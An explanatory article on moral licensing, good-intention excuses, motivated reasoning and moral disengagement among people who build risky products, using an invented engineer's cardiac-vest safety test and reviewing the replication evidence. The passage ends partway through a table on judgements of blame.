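# Moral licensing and good intentions as an excuse among people who build risky technologies

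## What are moral licensing and intention-based excuses?

In social psychology, moral licensing means that doing, recalling or planning something good leads a person to behave less morally than they otherwise would. An intention-based excuse is the claim that people deserve less blame, or the risks they create less scrutiny, because they meant well. Both ideas matter in industries where the people who build a dangerous product also judge how dangerous it is, and where many of them took the job to do some good. Makers of drugs and medical devices are familiar examples, and AI companies are a newer one. People who suspect such builders of carelessness often confuse these ideas with motivated reasoning and moral disengagement. An invented case helps to distinguish the four.

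Joan is an engineer who has spent six years on a vest that detects cardiac arrest and delivers a shock. She believes it will save lives, and she is probably right. Before it goes on sale, she must sign off a safety test in which 200 vests ran for 1,000 hours each. Two of them fired when nothing was wrong. If the vests were at fault, about one wearer in twelve would get a needless shock in a year of constant use. But the test bench may have caused both firings, in which case the vests ran without a failure. Company procedure calls for a repeat on another bench, which takes six weeks, but Joan may waive it if she judges that the bench was to blame. She owes the company a risk assessment, which is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, made to decide what precautions to take.

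### Credits, credentials and consistency

Two years ago Joan forced the recall of a batch of faulty chargers that her managers wanted to leave in use. If licensing is at work, that good deed makes her more likely to waive the repeat run now. In *Moral Self-Licensing*, Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) argue that this happens because people who feel sure of their own goodness worry less that a dubious act will make them feel or look bad. They distinguish two versions of the effect.

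Moral credits work like savings. A person builds them up through good deeds and uses them to offset a later act that they still see as wrong. Joan knows she ought to order the repeat, but she feels that the recall has earned her some slack, so she waives it. She thinks as badly of the waiver as anyone else would, and likes herself a little less afterwards. The credits also get used up, so she should soon go back to following procedure.

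Moral credentials change how a person interprets a later act. Joan reasons that an engineer who recalls chargers against her managers' wishes is not someone who cuts corners, so her waiver must be sound professional judgement. The waiver no longer looks wrong to her, and she feels no guilt. Justifying it doesn't use up her good deed, so she could waive later tests on the same ground.

Credentials pose the greater risk of the two, because Joan feels no guilt that might slow her down. But Merritt and colleagues expect them to work mainly when the old deed and the new act belong to the same field and the new act is ambiguous. The waiver meets both conditions. Forging the test log would not, because no record of past recalls could make a forgery look like something else. Most of the experiments they reviewed fit either version, so the distinction was then more a set of predictions than a finding.

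Joan may not need to recall a past good deed. Effron and Conway (2015) report in *When Virtue Leads to Villainy* that planning to do good can be enough, and that people who need a licence sometimes create one, for instance by reinterpreting something they did earlier. This matters for builders like Joan, whose vest has not saved anybody yet, because their best deed usually lies in the future.

The opposite pattern is moral consistency, in which one good act makes further good acts more likely. Having forced the recall, Joan orders the repeat run because that is how she works. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, conclude that consistency is more likely when people think abstractly about how an act connects to their values, and licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. Effron and Conway add that licensing seems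 most likely when people see their good behaviour as evidence that they are not bad, without treating morality as central to who they are. If so, an engineer with a deep sense of mission could be less prone to licensing than one who keeps count of the lives saved. Psychologists still dispute how strong these effects are outside a few well-known experiments.

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo extends licensing from conduct to thinking in *I'm, like, a very smart person* (2021). He uses the term epistemic self-licensing for cases where people cite their own intellectual qualities as grounds for skipping a safeguard. In one of his examples, a scientist about to take part in hiring knows that hiding candidates' identities is among the best defences against bias, but skips this step because his training has taught him to weigh evidence objectively. He has mistaken a credential he holds (the training)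 for one he lacks (freedom from bias). Joan makes the same mistake if she decides that twenty years of reading test data excuse her from asking a colleague to read these data. DiPaolo does not think such reasoning is always faulty. An expert may be right to hold her ground against a novice because she is the expert. Joan's case depends on whether she has the credential she thinks she has, and whether it makes the skipped check unnecessary. DiPaolo says that he is describing a possible failure and that his argument does not depend on how often it happens.

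### Excuse and justification

Suppose Joan waives the repeat, the vests turn out to be at fault, and a wearer falls downstairs after a needless shock. Joan tells the inquiry, "I was trying to save lives." She could be offering a justification or an excuse, a distinction philosophers usually take from J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility for it, or any. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification and "there was a wasp" is an excuse. Likewise, a soldier may justify a killing because it happened in battle, while someone else may plead that a killing was accidental, if reckless.

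Joan is offering a justification if she means that six weeks of delay would have killed more people than the needless shocks did. The inquiry can check this by asking how many arrests the vests would have caught in six weeks, how many false shocks they gave, and how many of those did serious harm. She is offering an excuse if she grants that she should have ordered the repeat, but asks the inquiry to judge her more gently because of what she was trying to achieve. This second plea is the intention-based excuse. It goes further than "I didn't mean to hurt anyone", which nearly every engineer could say truthfully after nearly every accident.

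Austin wrote that few excuses "get us out of it completely". If he had broken your dish, his best defence might be clumsiness, which is itself a fault. Joan's good purpose similarly leaves her open to a charge of negligence. Austin also noted that "blame" can mean disapproving of what someone did or holding them responsible for it. A justification addresses the disapproval, while an excuse addresses only the responsibility, so even a completely successful excuse does not make the vest any safer.

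The line between justifications and excuses is not sharp. Austin was unsure where a plea of provocation belongs, and Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that both justifications and excuses exculpate, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that philosophers have found it hard to agree on how they differ. A rough distinction is enough here, because the trouble starts when someone uses the plea before any harm has happened. Someone who says "We mean well, so you need not look so closely" is taking a consideration about how to judge Joan and applying it to the vest. The plea has some merit, since a builder who badly wants nobody to get hurt may well have looked harder for faults than an indifferent one, in which case her motives are some evidence about her product. Whether they are good evidence is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over well-meaning builders is about that question.

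By itself, the intention-based excuse predicts only what Joan will say and what she hopes others will accept. She could offer it whether her risk assessment was careful or careless.

### Motivated reasoning and moral disengagement

Licensing through moral credits doesn't change Joan's estimate of the danger, so she can put the odds at one in twelve and sign anyway. Motivated reasoning changes the estimate itself, because wanting a conclusion affects which evidence she seeks, believes or remembers. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, which lead people to use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the problem, from directional goals, which lead them to use those most likely to produce the answer they want. People reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can build a seemingly reasonable case for them. In *The Mechanics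 of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) similarly argue against the saying that people believe what they want to believe, because a wish has to affect belief through reasoning.

Joan reads the test bench's maintenance log, finds a loose earth cable, and stops reading. She can blame the cable for two vests firing, but she couldn't have blamed it if forty had fired on three benches. She could also have the two vests opened that afternoon, but she doesn't ask. This is wilful ignorance, which means avoiding available information because it would make a preferred act harder to justify.

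A bonus tied to the launch date could bias her reading of the log in the same way as a noble aim. A noble aim need not bias it, because someone who cares about the wearers has a strong reason to want the true figure, which is an accuracy goal. A good purpose may, however, add a respectable reason for wanting the vest to pass. Experiments are needed to show how much such wishes change estimates.

Moral disengagement is Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off self-blame, such as citing a worthy cause or spreading responsibility. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts from the view that people ordinarily hold themselves to their standards by anticipating self-reproach, and describes eight ways in which the reproach fails to arrive. Joan has a version of each:

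- Moral justification presents a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose. ("Every week of delay costs lives.")
- Flattering comparison, which Bandura calls advantageous comparison, sets the act beside something worse. ("A needless shock is nothing next to an untreated arrest.")
- Euphemistic labelling gives it a milder name. (The misfires become "unscheduled therapy events".)
- Displacement of responsibility puts the decision on an authority. ("The director wants it signed.")
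- Diffusion of responsibility spreads it over a group. ("Eleven of us sign this file.")
- Disregard or distortion of consequences keeps the harm small or out of sight. ("Two firings aren't a pattern.")
- Dehumanisation strips the people harmed of their human qualities. (Wearers become "complaints".)
- Attribution of blame turns the fault on them. ("They must have strapped it on wrong.")

Of Bandura's eight mechanisms, only moral justification and flattering comparison rest on good purposes. Someone who cared nothing for cardiac patients could use the other six just as well. Bandura counts the first two, together with euphemism, as the most powerful set, because a high purpose not only silences self-reproach but also leads people to approve of themselves for the harmful act. His "moral justification" is a psychological process, whereas Austin used "justification" to mean a defence that may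 be perfectly good. The process can work as easily from a true premise as from a false one, and it might be true that delay would lead to deaths.

Bandura also explains how disengagement could distort a person's estimate of risk. People who defend a harmful act by its results first dismiss milder alternatives as ineffective, then judge that the act will prevent more suffering than it causes. Because the future is uncertain, that judgment is imprecise, and people who prefer the drastic option can exaggerate the threat it is supposed to address. In Joan's case, wanting to launch would raise her estimate of how many people will die if she delays. Bandura also noticed wilful ignorance in officials who avoid asking obvious questions so that they won't learn the answers.

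His cases were massacres, executions and arms dealing, which are very different from signing a test report early. In *Moral Disengagement in the Corporate World*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) applied the scheme to cases closer to ordinary business. They coded internal documents and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries and from industries whose work causes silicosis, a lung disease. They found all but one of the mechanisms in every industry. This is good evidence that companies talk this way, but weaker evidence about what the speakers believed, since people who clearly understood the harm would have reason to use the same words.

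### The claim as a chain

The suspicion that good intentions make builders worse judges of danger breaks up into four links:

1. Builders believe that they mean well.
2. The belief lowers their scrutiny of their own work.
3. Lower scrutiny yields lower risk estimates.
4. Lower estimates yield weaker precautions.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. Good evidence that Joan is sincere doesn't show whether she opened the two vests. Believing in her own good purpose might make her check more carefully, as moral consistency would predict. Checking less might leave her estimate of the danger vague rather than low, and some people fear a danger more when they haven't looked into it. A low estimate need not weaken precautions if a regulator requires the repeat run regardless of what Joan thinks. Even if each of the four links held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the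 rest, all four would hold together in only about one case in four.

Weak precautions can also arise without the chain. Joan may be short of money or time, or she may use moral credits to justify skipping the test even though she has an accurate estimate. A well-meaning company's poor safety record is therefore weak evidence for the chain until someone compares it with the record of an indifferent company under the same pressures.

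There is little direct evidence about AI developers. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, review many biases that could distort how developers and policymakers see AI risks and set priorities, and they propose experiments to test whether the biases operate as predicted in this setting. Most of the usable evidence comes from psychology laboratories and older industries.

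Researchers usually report laboratory results as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If people who have just done a good deed cheat more than people in a control group, and the effect size is d = 0.3, the average person in the first group cheats more than about 62 per cent of the control group, assuming the usual bell curve. Publication bias, which arises when positive results are published more often than null ones, can inflate such figures. If ten laboratories look for an effect and only the three that find it publish, the average of the published studies will overstate the effect.

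A different difficulty with the records of industries is who did the judging. An independent check is a review by someone whose pay, career and access do not depend on the party reviewed. Joan's deputy could not provide one, and neither could a testing firm that her company pays and can drop next year, even if its staff are honest.

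## Does doing good make people behave worse afterwards?

Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments on moral licensing since 2001. In 2015 Effron and Conway called the effect "reliable, though modestly sized". Larger studies and corrections for publication bias have since lowered the average estimate towards zero, although licensing may still occur when people know they are being watched.

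### The first experiments

The research started with hiring decisions. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, ran three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. The second, with 132 students, went like this:

1. Each student chose one of five applicants for a starting job at a consulting firm. The fourth applicant was plainly the best, with the top grades and a degree from a prestigious college. For some students this star was a white woman or a Black man. For the control group he was a white man. The other four applicants were always white men.
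2. The students answered three filler questions.
3. They then read about a second job. Half of them imagined running a cement company that needed someone to tour building sites and bargain with foremen. The other half imagined being the police chief of a rural town where officers told racist jokes and the last Black patrolman had quit within a year. The students rated whether the job suited a man better than a woman, or a white officer better than a Black one, on a seven-point scale with "no difference" at 4.

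Over 83 per cent of the students picked the star. In the second task, the control group averaged 4.4, a slight lean towards the man or the white officer. Students who had been offered a woman or a Black man as the star leaned further, averaging 4.8. When Monin and Miller excluded the 22 students who had not picked the star, the gap widened slightly, with these students averaging 4.9 and the control group 4.3.

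Monin and Miller think many students already suspected that a man would do better on the building sites, and that having just picked a woman made them more comfortable saying so. They don't think the first choice made anyone more prejudiced. If the same thing happened to Joan, the engineer with the defibrillator vest, her recall of the chargers would weaken whatever was holding back a wish to launch that she already had.

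They also concede that picking the star candidate proved very little, since she was so much better qualified than the others that rejecting her would have hurt the firm. They take this as a sign that people give themselves strong credentials for small deeds. A sceptic could argue instead that the experiment barely affected anyone's sense of being good, in which case something else produced the difference.

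The first experiment used a different good deed, rejecting sexist statements. One group of students judged five blatant statements, such as that most women are "not really smart", and then considered the cement job. Another group judged milder versions about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group judged no statements. Men who had rejected the blatant statements favoured a man for the job more than men in the other groups did (5.1, against 4.4 and 4.6). Women's answers hardly differed between groups. Monin and Miller had not expected this difference between men and women, and suggested afterwards that the statements had insulted the women instead of making them feel good about themselves. They ruled out the explanation that merely reading sexist remarks makes men more sexist, because 39 other men who rated how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting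 them, showed no such shift.

### How large is the effect?

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31. If one person were picked at random from the licensed group and one from the control group, the one who had done a good deed would behave worse about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Even taken at face value, this would be a small influence, too small to predict what a particular engineer will do.

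There were reasons to be cautious about this result. Blanken and her co-authors found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. The studies were also small, with about 81 participants on average. A study with two equal groups needs about 330 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, and one with 81 people has little more than a 25% chance. When studies with so little chance of detecting an effect keep finding one, studies that found none are probably going unreported.

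Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They started from a later meta-analysis of 106 effects. It listed one effect of about 0.5 twice, both times as more than 3, because the original paper had mislabelled its standard errors. After fixing such mistakes and merging results from the same participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 effects averaging 0.27, to which they applied two corrections.

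The first, called PET-PEESE, relies on small studies being noisier than large ones. If researchers publish everything, the small studies should still average about the same effect as the large ones. If they publish mainly successes, the published small studies will show bigger effects, because in a small sample only a big effect is statistically significant. Kuper and Bott found that smaller studies did show bigger effects. They fitted a line to the trend and extended it to an imaginary study with no sampling error, which gave an effect of -0.05, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.26 to 0.16.

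The second correction, a three-parameter selection model, estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published and adjusts the average accordingly. The adjusted average was 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

One method finds no licensing on average, and the other finds a little. Any true average effect between 0.06 and 0.16 would fit both. Kuper and Bott think the first method may correct too much and the second too little. The second method, a selection model, assumed that results count as successes only if they pass the conventional significance test, but licensing researchers had sometimes treated results that narrowly missed it as support. When Kuper and Bott relaxed the threshold, the second estimate also dropped to about 0.05 or lower. They ran that check only after seeing that the two methods disagreed, and they warn against relying on it.

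Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that earlier reviewers had included only studies in which the experimenters predicted licensing. They had left out studies that used the same design but whose experimenters expected moral consistency, which biased the average. Ferguson and colleagues pooled both kinds, 217 effects from 31,242 participants, and found reliable licensing only where the second act was a bad one, such as cheating (g = 0.25). An earlier good deed did not reliably reduce later good acts, such as giving to charity. In one group of studies, people who had agreed to a small charitable request became more likely to agree to a larger one. This "foot-in-the-door" effect (g = 0.44) was larger than the licensing effect.

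The idea of moral credits does not fit this pattern well. If good deeds earned credits, people should use them to excuse giving less as readily as cheating more. Ferguson and colleagues say that no current theory readily explains the pattern. It is also hard to apply to safety work, where the same decision can count as a bad act or as a good act left undone. Joan's waiver is a bad act if skipping a required test breaches procedure, and a good act left undone if ordering the repeat is extra diligence. Based on the meta-analysis, we would expect some licensing in the first case and none in the second.

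### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Statistical corrections depend on guesses about missing studies. Researchers can avoid the guesswork by repeating the experiments with more people and reporting whatever they find.

The best result for licensing came from a project in which many laboratories repeated Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 participants. They found the effect, but Kuper and Bott put its size at 0.15, compared with Ferguson and colleagues' figure of 0.87 for the original study. At 0.15, about 56 per cent of the licensed group would behave worse than the control group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. That difference is hard to detect without thousands of participants.

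Another repetition went worse for the theory. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the consulting-firm experiment with 932 Americans recruited online. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data, so the researchers could not quietly drop an unwelcome result. In the police scenario, the effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08, depending on which participants they counted). In the cement scenario, the effect was reversed (between -0.38 and -0.50). People who had the chance to pick a woman for the first job were then less inclined to prefer a man for the second, as moral consistency would predict. Chambers (2024) called the result "a resounding non-replication" in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, the editorial recommendation that accompanied the paper.

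One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, suggested why the same procedure might work differently two decades later. Students in 2001 may have felt that they were choosing the star applicant despite her sex or his race, while people today may feel that they are choosing the applicant because of it. In the new study, more people picked the star when that applicant was a woman or Black than when he was a white man. If Bahník is right, the first choice may no longer feel like proof of fairness, and we can learn little from the replication about licensing by deeds that do feel like proof. His suggestion is hard to test because nobody asked the students in 2001 how moral their choice felt.

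Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a moral credential has a stronger effect when the good deed and the later behavior are in the same field, as credentials theory predicts. They found no evidence of this, but they also found no consistent effect overall, so there was little for a shared field to strengthen.

Other experiments had people write about their own virtues. In 2009 Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that students who told a story about themselves with words like "caring" and "generous" then pledged less to charity and cooperated less. Their groups had only 14 to 17 people each. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated the work with 105, 150 and 940 participants and found no licensing in any of the three studies. Pooling old and new results gave an effect size of d = 0.07, with an interval that included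 zero. Around half of the participants wrote about somebody else or used the words to deny having the trait, but an analysis of only those who had followed the instructions found no licensing either.

Two of these replications included the task in this literature that comes closest to Joan's position. Participants imagined managing a factory that had agreed to run its toxic-gas filters 60 per cent of the time, at a cost to the company. They said how long they would actually run the filters, then estimated how much environmental damage would follow if the filters ran less than agreed. Writing about their own good qualities changed neither the decision nor the estimate. The factory was hypothetical, the writing exercise was a weak reminder of virtue, and the damage estimate was only a secondary measure. Still, the task directly tested whether feeling good about oneself lowers a risk estimate,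 and the larger study had 940 participants.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues chose at random which experiments to repeat, to avoid the charge of picking easy targets. They have presented their audit in conference slides titled *Moral Licensing*, which give less detail than a paper would. From 224 articles, they identified about 110 experiments that could run online, drew a sample, registered their methods in advance and recruited two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Some experiments tested two effects, so the audit covered 25 findings.

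| Result | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8 per cent is two findings out of 25, one of which was only marginally significant. Both concerned bad acts (one was under-reporting income), while the five cases of consistency concerned charity and the environment. Ferguson and colleagues found the same split, though seven results are very little evidence of a pattern.

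Donnelly and colleagues also calculated that, if the effects are as small as those found in the replications, the median original experiment had an 11 per cent chance of detecting its effect. Yet 73 per cent of the original findings were positive. Luck doesn't produce a gap that wide, so researchers must have been selective, either in what they published or in how they analysed their data. The audit's main weakness is that all of its replications ran online, where participants sit alone at a screen.

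Some of the older experiments are also flawed because they lack a neutral group. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, the review by Mullen and Monin, describes these as "donut" experiments because the middle is missing. They compare people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. If the first group gives less to charity, the reason may be that guilt led the second group to give more. Conway and Peetz reported a difference of this kind in 2012. When Rotella and Barclay repeated the experiment in 2020 with a neutral group added, people who recalled a good deed gave more than either of the other groups.

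Mullen and Monin propose that abstract thinking favours consistency and concrete thinking favours licensing, but they also found a gap in the evidence for this. Many experiments find that a factor of this kind changes the result, but almost none show clear consistency under one condition and clear licensing under the other, as the proposal requires. Effron, one of the main proponents of moral licensing theory, concedes in Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad* that the theory cannot predict whether a given good deed will lead to bad behaviour.

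### Does the licence need an audience?

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, argue that licensing is real but depends on being observed by others, and that psychologists stopped detecting it when they moved their experiments from the laboratory to the internet. The failed replications could also mean that the effect was never real.

A meta-analysis covered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders sorted the experiments by whether anyone could see what the participants did. Unobserved participants worked alone or online, while observed participants gave their answers to the experimenter or knew that someone would see them. The licensing effect was 0.13 for unobserved participants and 0.65 for observed ones. After correction for publication bias, it was about zero for unobserved participants and 0.51 for observed ones. The corrected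 effect was also near zero in studies where other people were merely in the room.

Rotella and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a good reputation takes more effort to build than to keep. People who have seen someone act well judge that person's next act more leniently, so the person can behave slightly worse in front of them without harming their reputation. This doesn't require conscious calculation. Someone alone at a screen has no reputation to draw on and no particular reason to reflect on how good they have been.

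If this is right, Joan's decision to recall the chargers would matter most when she presents the waiver to colleagues who remember the recall. She might ask them to accept a weaker case than she would present to strangers. When she reads the test bench's log alone, the recall would give her little or no licence, and her private estimate of the danger might not change. People who suspect that good intentions corrupt judgement usually have that private estimate in mind. Licensing by reputation would instead affect what people think they can get others to accept. That is perhaps easier to fix, since a reviewer who had never heard of the recall would not be swayed by it.

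The evidence that moral licensing is stronger when people are observed is thin. The estimate for observed participants comes from 11 effects from 546 people, and its corrected interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues compared experiments that differed in how visible participants were, rather than assigning people to be watched or left alone, so some other difference between the experiments could be responsible. Still, the 11 effects agree with one another fairly well, and a rougher comparison also found a larger effect in person. Before correction, in-person studies averaged 0.30 and online ones 0.07.

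One experiment varied the audience directly, and its result counted against the reputation explanation. In Monin and Miller's third study, some students picked the Black star applicant for one experimenter, then did the police task for a second who apparently knew nothing of the first choice. If the licence came from reputation, it should have disappeared when the experimenter changed. But these students averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who did both tasks for one experimenter (4.9) and well above the control group (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. However, the three groups had only 30 students in total, and a difference between groups of about ten can easily arise by chance. A large experiment with the same design would do more to settle the question than another meta-analysis.

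Rotella and colleagues also tested the two conditions that should favour credentials, an ambiguous second act and a good deed in the same field, and found that neither made a difference. Coders may have judged ambiguity differently from the participants, so this result doesn't refute the predictions that would make licensing likely in Joan's case, but those predictions have little support so far.

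### When observers excuse a good person

A licence based on reputation works only if other people accept it. *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) tested this by telling participants about a person's good deeds and then about a dubious act by the same person. A pilot study confirmed that the good deeds made participants more forgiving. Two further studies showed that their forgiveness depended on how blatant the act was and whether it was in the same area as the good deeds.

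When the act was blatant, only good deeds in a different field helped. Participants were readier to excuse sexual harassment by someone who had fought drug use among teenagers, but not by someone who had fought sexual harassment, who looked like a hypocrite. One explanation is that work against drug use is unrelated to harassment, so observers can still count it in the person's favour. Work against harassment shows that he knew the act was wrong and had told other people not to do it. Once he has plainly done it himself, observers can no longer take his record as a sign that he meant something innocent, and his earlier stand looks insincere.

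When the act was ambiguous and might not have been harassment, good deeds in either field softened participants' judgement, but they seem to have done so in different ways. Only good deeds in the same field made participants less likely to see the act as harassment, which is how moral credentials should work. Good deeds in the other field softened judgement without changing how participants interpreted the act, as moral credits should.

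Outsiders will therefore be most lenient toward a builder with a reputation for safety when the case is doubtful. If Joan waives the repeat of a test with an ambiguous result, her colleagues may remember the chargers and conclude that someone like her must have had a good reason. If she forged a log, remembering the chargers would make them judge her more harshly. Most decisions about risk are closer to the waiver than to the forgery, at least when people make them, because nobody yet knows whether the harm will come. So people tend to be more lenient toward a builder with a good safety record at the stage when closer scrutiny could still prevent an accident.

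Someone who has been careful about safety for years is probably more careful than average, so it makes sense for colleagues to consider that person's reputation. But they make a mistake if they rely on it instead of examining the case at hand.

People also seem to know that moral credentials are worth having. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) told participants that they would soon do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate or taking a test for hidden bias. They then went out of their way to show that they were not racist. Because expecting to do something doubtful can prompt a good deed beforehand, licensing is harder to identify in company records. If a firm gives to charity and then cuts corners, the giving may have loosened its managers' standards, or the managers may have already planned to cut corners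 and wanted to look good first.

### Good deeds not yet done, and good deeds by an employer

Cascio and Plant (2015), in *Prospective Moral Licensing*, tested whether planning a good deed is enough to license a bad one. In four studies, participants expected to help at a fundraiser or give blood. In two of the studies they then made a decision that could be racially biased, and in the other two they revealed their racial attitudes.

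Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of the four studies, which had 94 students. Researchers asked some of them whether they would give blood at a drive in the next few weeks, and 25 said yes. Another 29 answered a question with no moral content, and 27 got no question. All the students then filled in a 20-item questionnaire about their attitudes to Black people. The 25 who had agreed to give blood expressed more prejudice than either of the other groups.

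The groups add up to 81, which leaves 13 students unaccounted for, presumably those who were asked and said no. If so, the "moral" group contains only people willing to give blood, while the other groups also include unwilling people. Willing donors may have different attitudes for reasons unrelated to licensing. The groups are also so small that the study could reliably detect only an effect of around 0.8, far larger than any found in the big replications. Cascio and Plant got similar results in all four studies, but equally small experiments have failed to replicate, which is a reason to wait for a larger one. Their participants had also just told an experimenter about their good intentions, so reputation could explain the result as well as self-image.

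At work, the employer is often the one doing the good deed. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) tested whether an employer's good deed can also license bad behaviour by its workers, using real workers who did not know they were in a study. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images. They paid part of the wage upfront to tempt workers, who could take the money and do nothing, or cheat by claiming that an image was unreadable.

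In the published version of List and Momeni's paper, which covered more than 1,500 workers, 24 per cent more workers shirked when the firm was presented as socially responsible. If 20 in every 100 would have shirked anyway, an increase of that size would make it about 25. Their earlier working paper reported a 20 per cent increase among more than 3,000 workers. These results are much better evidence than a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, because the samples were large, the money was real and the cheating cost the employer something.

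List and Momeni's result also fits poorly with the claim that licensing needs an audience, since the workers were strangers working alone online, the setting in which Rotella and colleagues found no effect. The workers were not entirely unobserved, though, because their employer would see what they submitted. There are also other possible explanations besides licensing. Workers may have guessed that a charitable firm would be lenient with cheats, or rich enough not to miss the money. List and Momeni say that the pattern across their different versions of the job fits a model of licensing, which is a weaker claim than having shown that workers felt entitled to cheat.

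Even if they did feel entitled, they were slacking on a dull task for a firm they would probably never deal with again. For an engineer at a company with a noble mission, the product she might neglect is the good deed itself. Cutting corners on the vest would harm the people it is meant to save. Nobody has yet run this experiment on a workforce whose mission and risk come from the same product.

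## Do good intentions excuse harm, and do people overrate their own?

Good intentions can lessen the blame a person deserves for causing harm, but they rarely remove it. They are also weak evidence that the harm was unlikely. People tend to give their own intentions more credit than anyone else's.

Suppose again that Joan waived the repeat test of her defibrillator vest, that a wearer fell downstairs after a needless shock, and that she tells the inquiry she was trying to save lives. Her excuse amounts to this argument:

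1. I intended to do good.
2. I did not intend the harm.
3. People deserve blame only for harm they intend.
4. So I am not to blame.

Some builders make the same plea before anything has gone wrong, and end it differently: so my project needs less scrutiny.

If people deserve blame only for harm they intend, and Joan did not intend this harm, she is blameless whether she built the vest to save lives or to make money. Her good purpose matters only as evidence that she is telling the truth about not intending the harm, since someone who wanted to save cardiac patients probably didn't want to hurt them.

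### What counts as intending a harm

Joan foresaw that some wearers might get needless shocks, but the shocks were not part of her plan. Philosophers call such a harm a side effect, as opposed to a means, and many think it is easier to justify. Ordinary people seem to agree. According to Cushman and Young (2011), they judge harm to be worse when it is a necessary means to a greater good than when it is a side effect. Joan gains nothing when a vest misfires, so the harm she causes is a side effect. The case is less clear for a company that ships early so that customers' complaints will reveal the faults, because its engineers learn from the misfires.

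However, people are less willing to call a bad side effect unintended than a good one. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme, which does the predicted harm. About four in five people said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and about the same share said he had *not* helped it intentionally. According to *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), people seem to treat foreseeing an outcome as enough to make it intentional when the act deserves blame, but not when it deserves praise.

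Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake caused by people's disapproval of the chairman or part of what "intentionally" ordinarily means. Either way, if Joan foresaw the shocks, an inquiry might not accept that they were unintended. Her best answer is that, unlike the chairman, she cared about the harm.

### Blame for harm that nobody intended

People who cause harm without meaning to are usually blamed less, but they can still be punished. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his partner. People generally forgive him, though they would condemn him if he had aimed at the partner. Intent also separates murder from manslaughter, but manslaughter is still a crime. In an example of Cushman's, Hal and Peter drive home drunk from the same bar, neither meaning any harm, and both skid. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts,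 while Peter kills a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison.

Lawyers grade the states of mind that lie between malice and innocent accident. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which it published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, has four levels. For Joan they would look roughly like this:

- Purpose: she wants wearers to get needless shocks.
- Knowledge: she doesn't want the shocks, but she is practically certain that they will happen.
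- Recklessness: she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the vests will misfire, and goes ahead anyway.
- Negligence: she is unaware of that risk, but a reasonable engineer in her position would have noticed it.

Good intentions rule out only the charge of causing harm on purpose. Joan knows that the vests may have been at fault, so she has most reason to fear a charge of recklessness. If she had persuaded herself that the test bench was to blame, the charge would be negligence. The number of wearers also matters, because more wearers make it more certain that someone will be harmed. If she learned that the vests were faulty, and a thousand people wore them constantly for a year, she should expect more than 80 of them to get a needless shock. She would be almost certain that some wearers would be shocked, even though she couldn't say which ones.

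A good purpose counts for something under the code because of the word "unjustifiable". A surgeon may take a risk with a dying patient that nobody may take for fun. Joan's plea that delay would lead to deaths is a justification of this kind, but nobody can assess it without knowing how often the vests misfire, which the repeat run was meant to measure.

Ordinary judgements of blame don't follow intention alone either. Cushman separated two parts of intention, the belief that an act will cause harm and the desire that it should. His participants read short stories in which he varied belief, desire and outcome independently. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she expects the heat to reach it, and whether she burns it. Each participant answered one kind of question on a seven-point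 scale, with 160 people per kind. The table shows what share of the variation in their ratings each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the act? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How permissible was it? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
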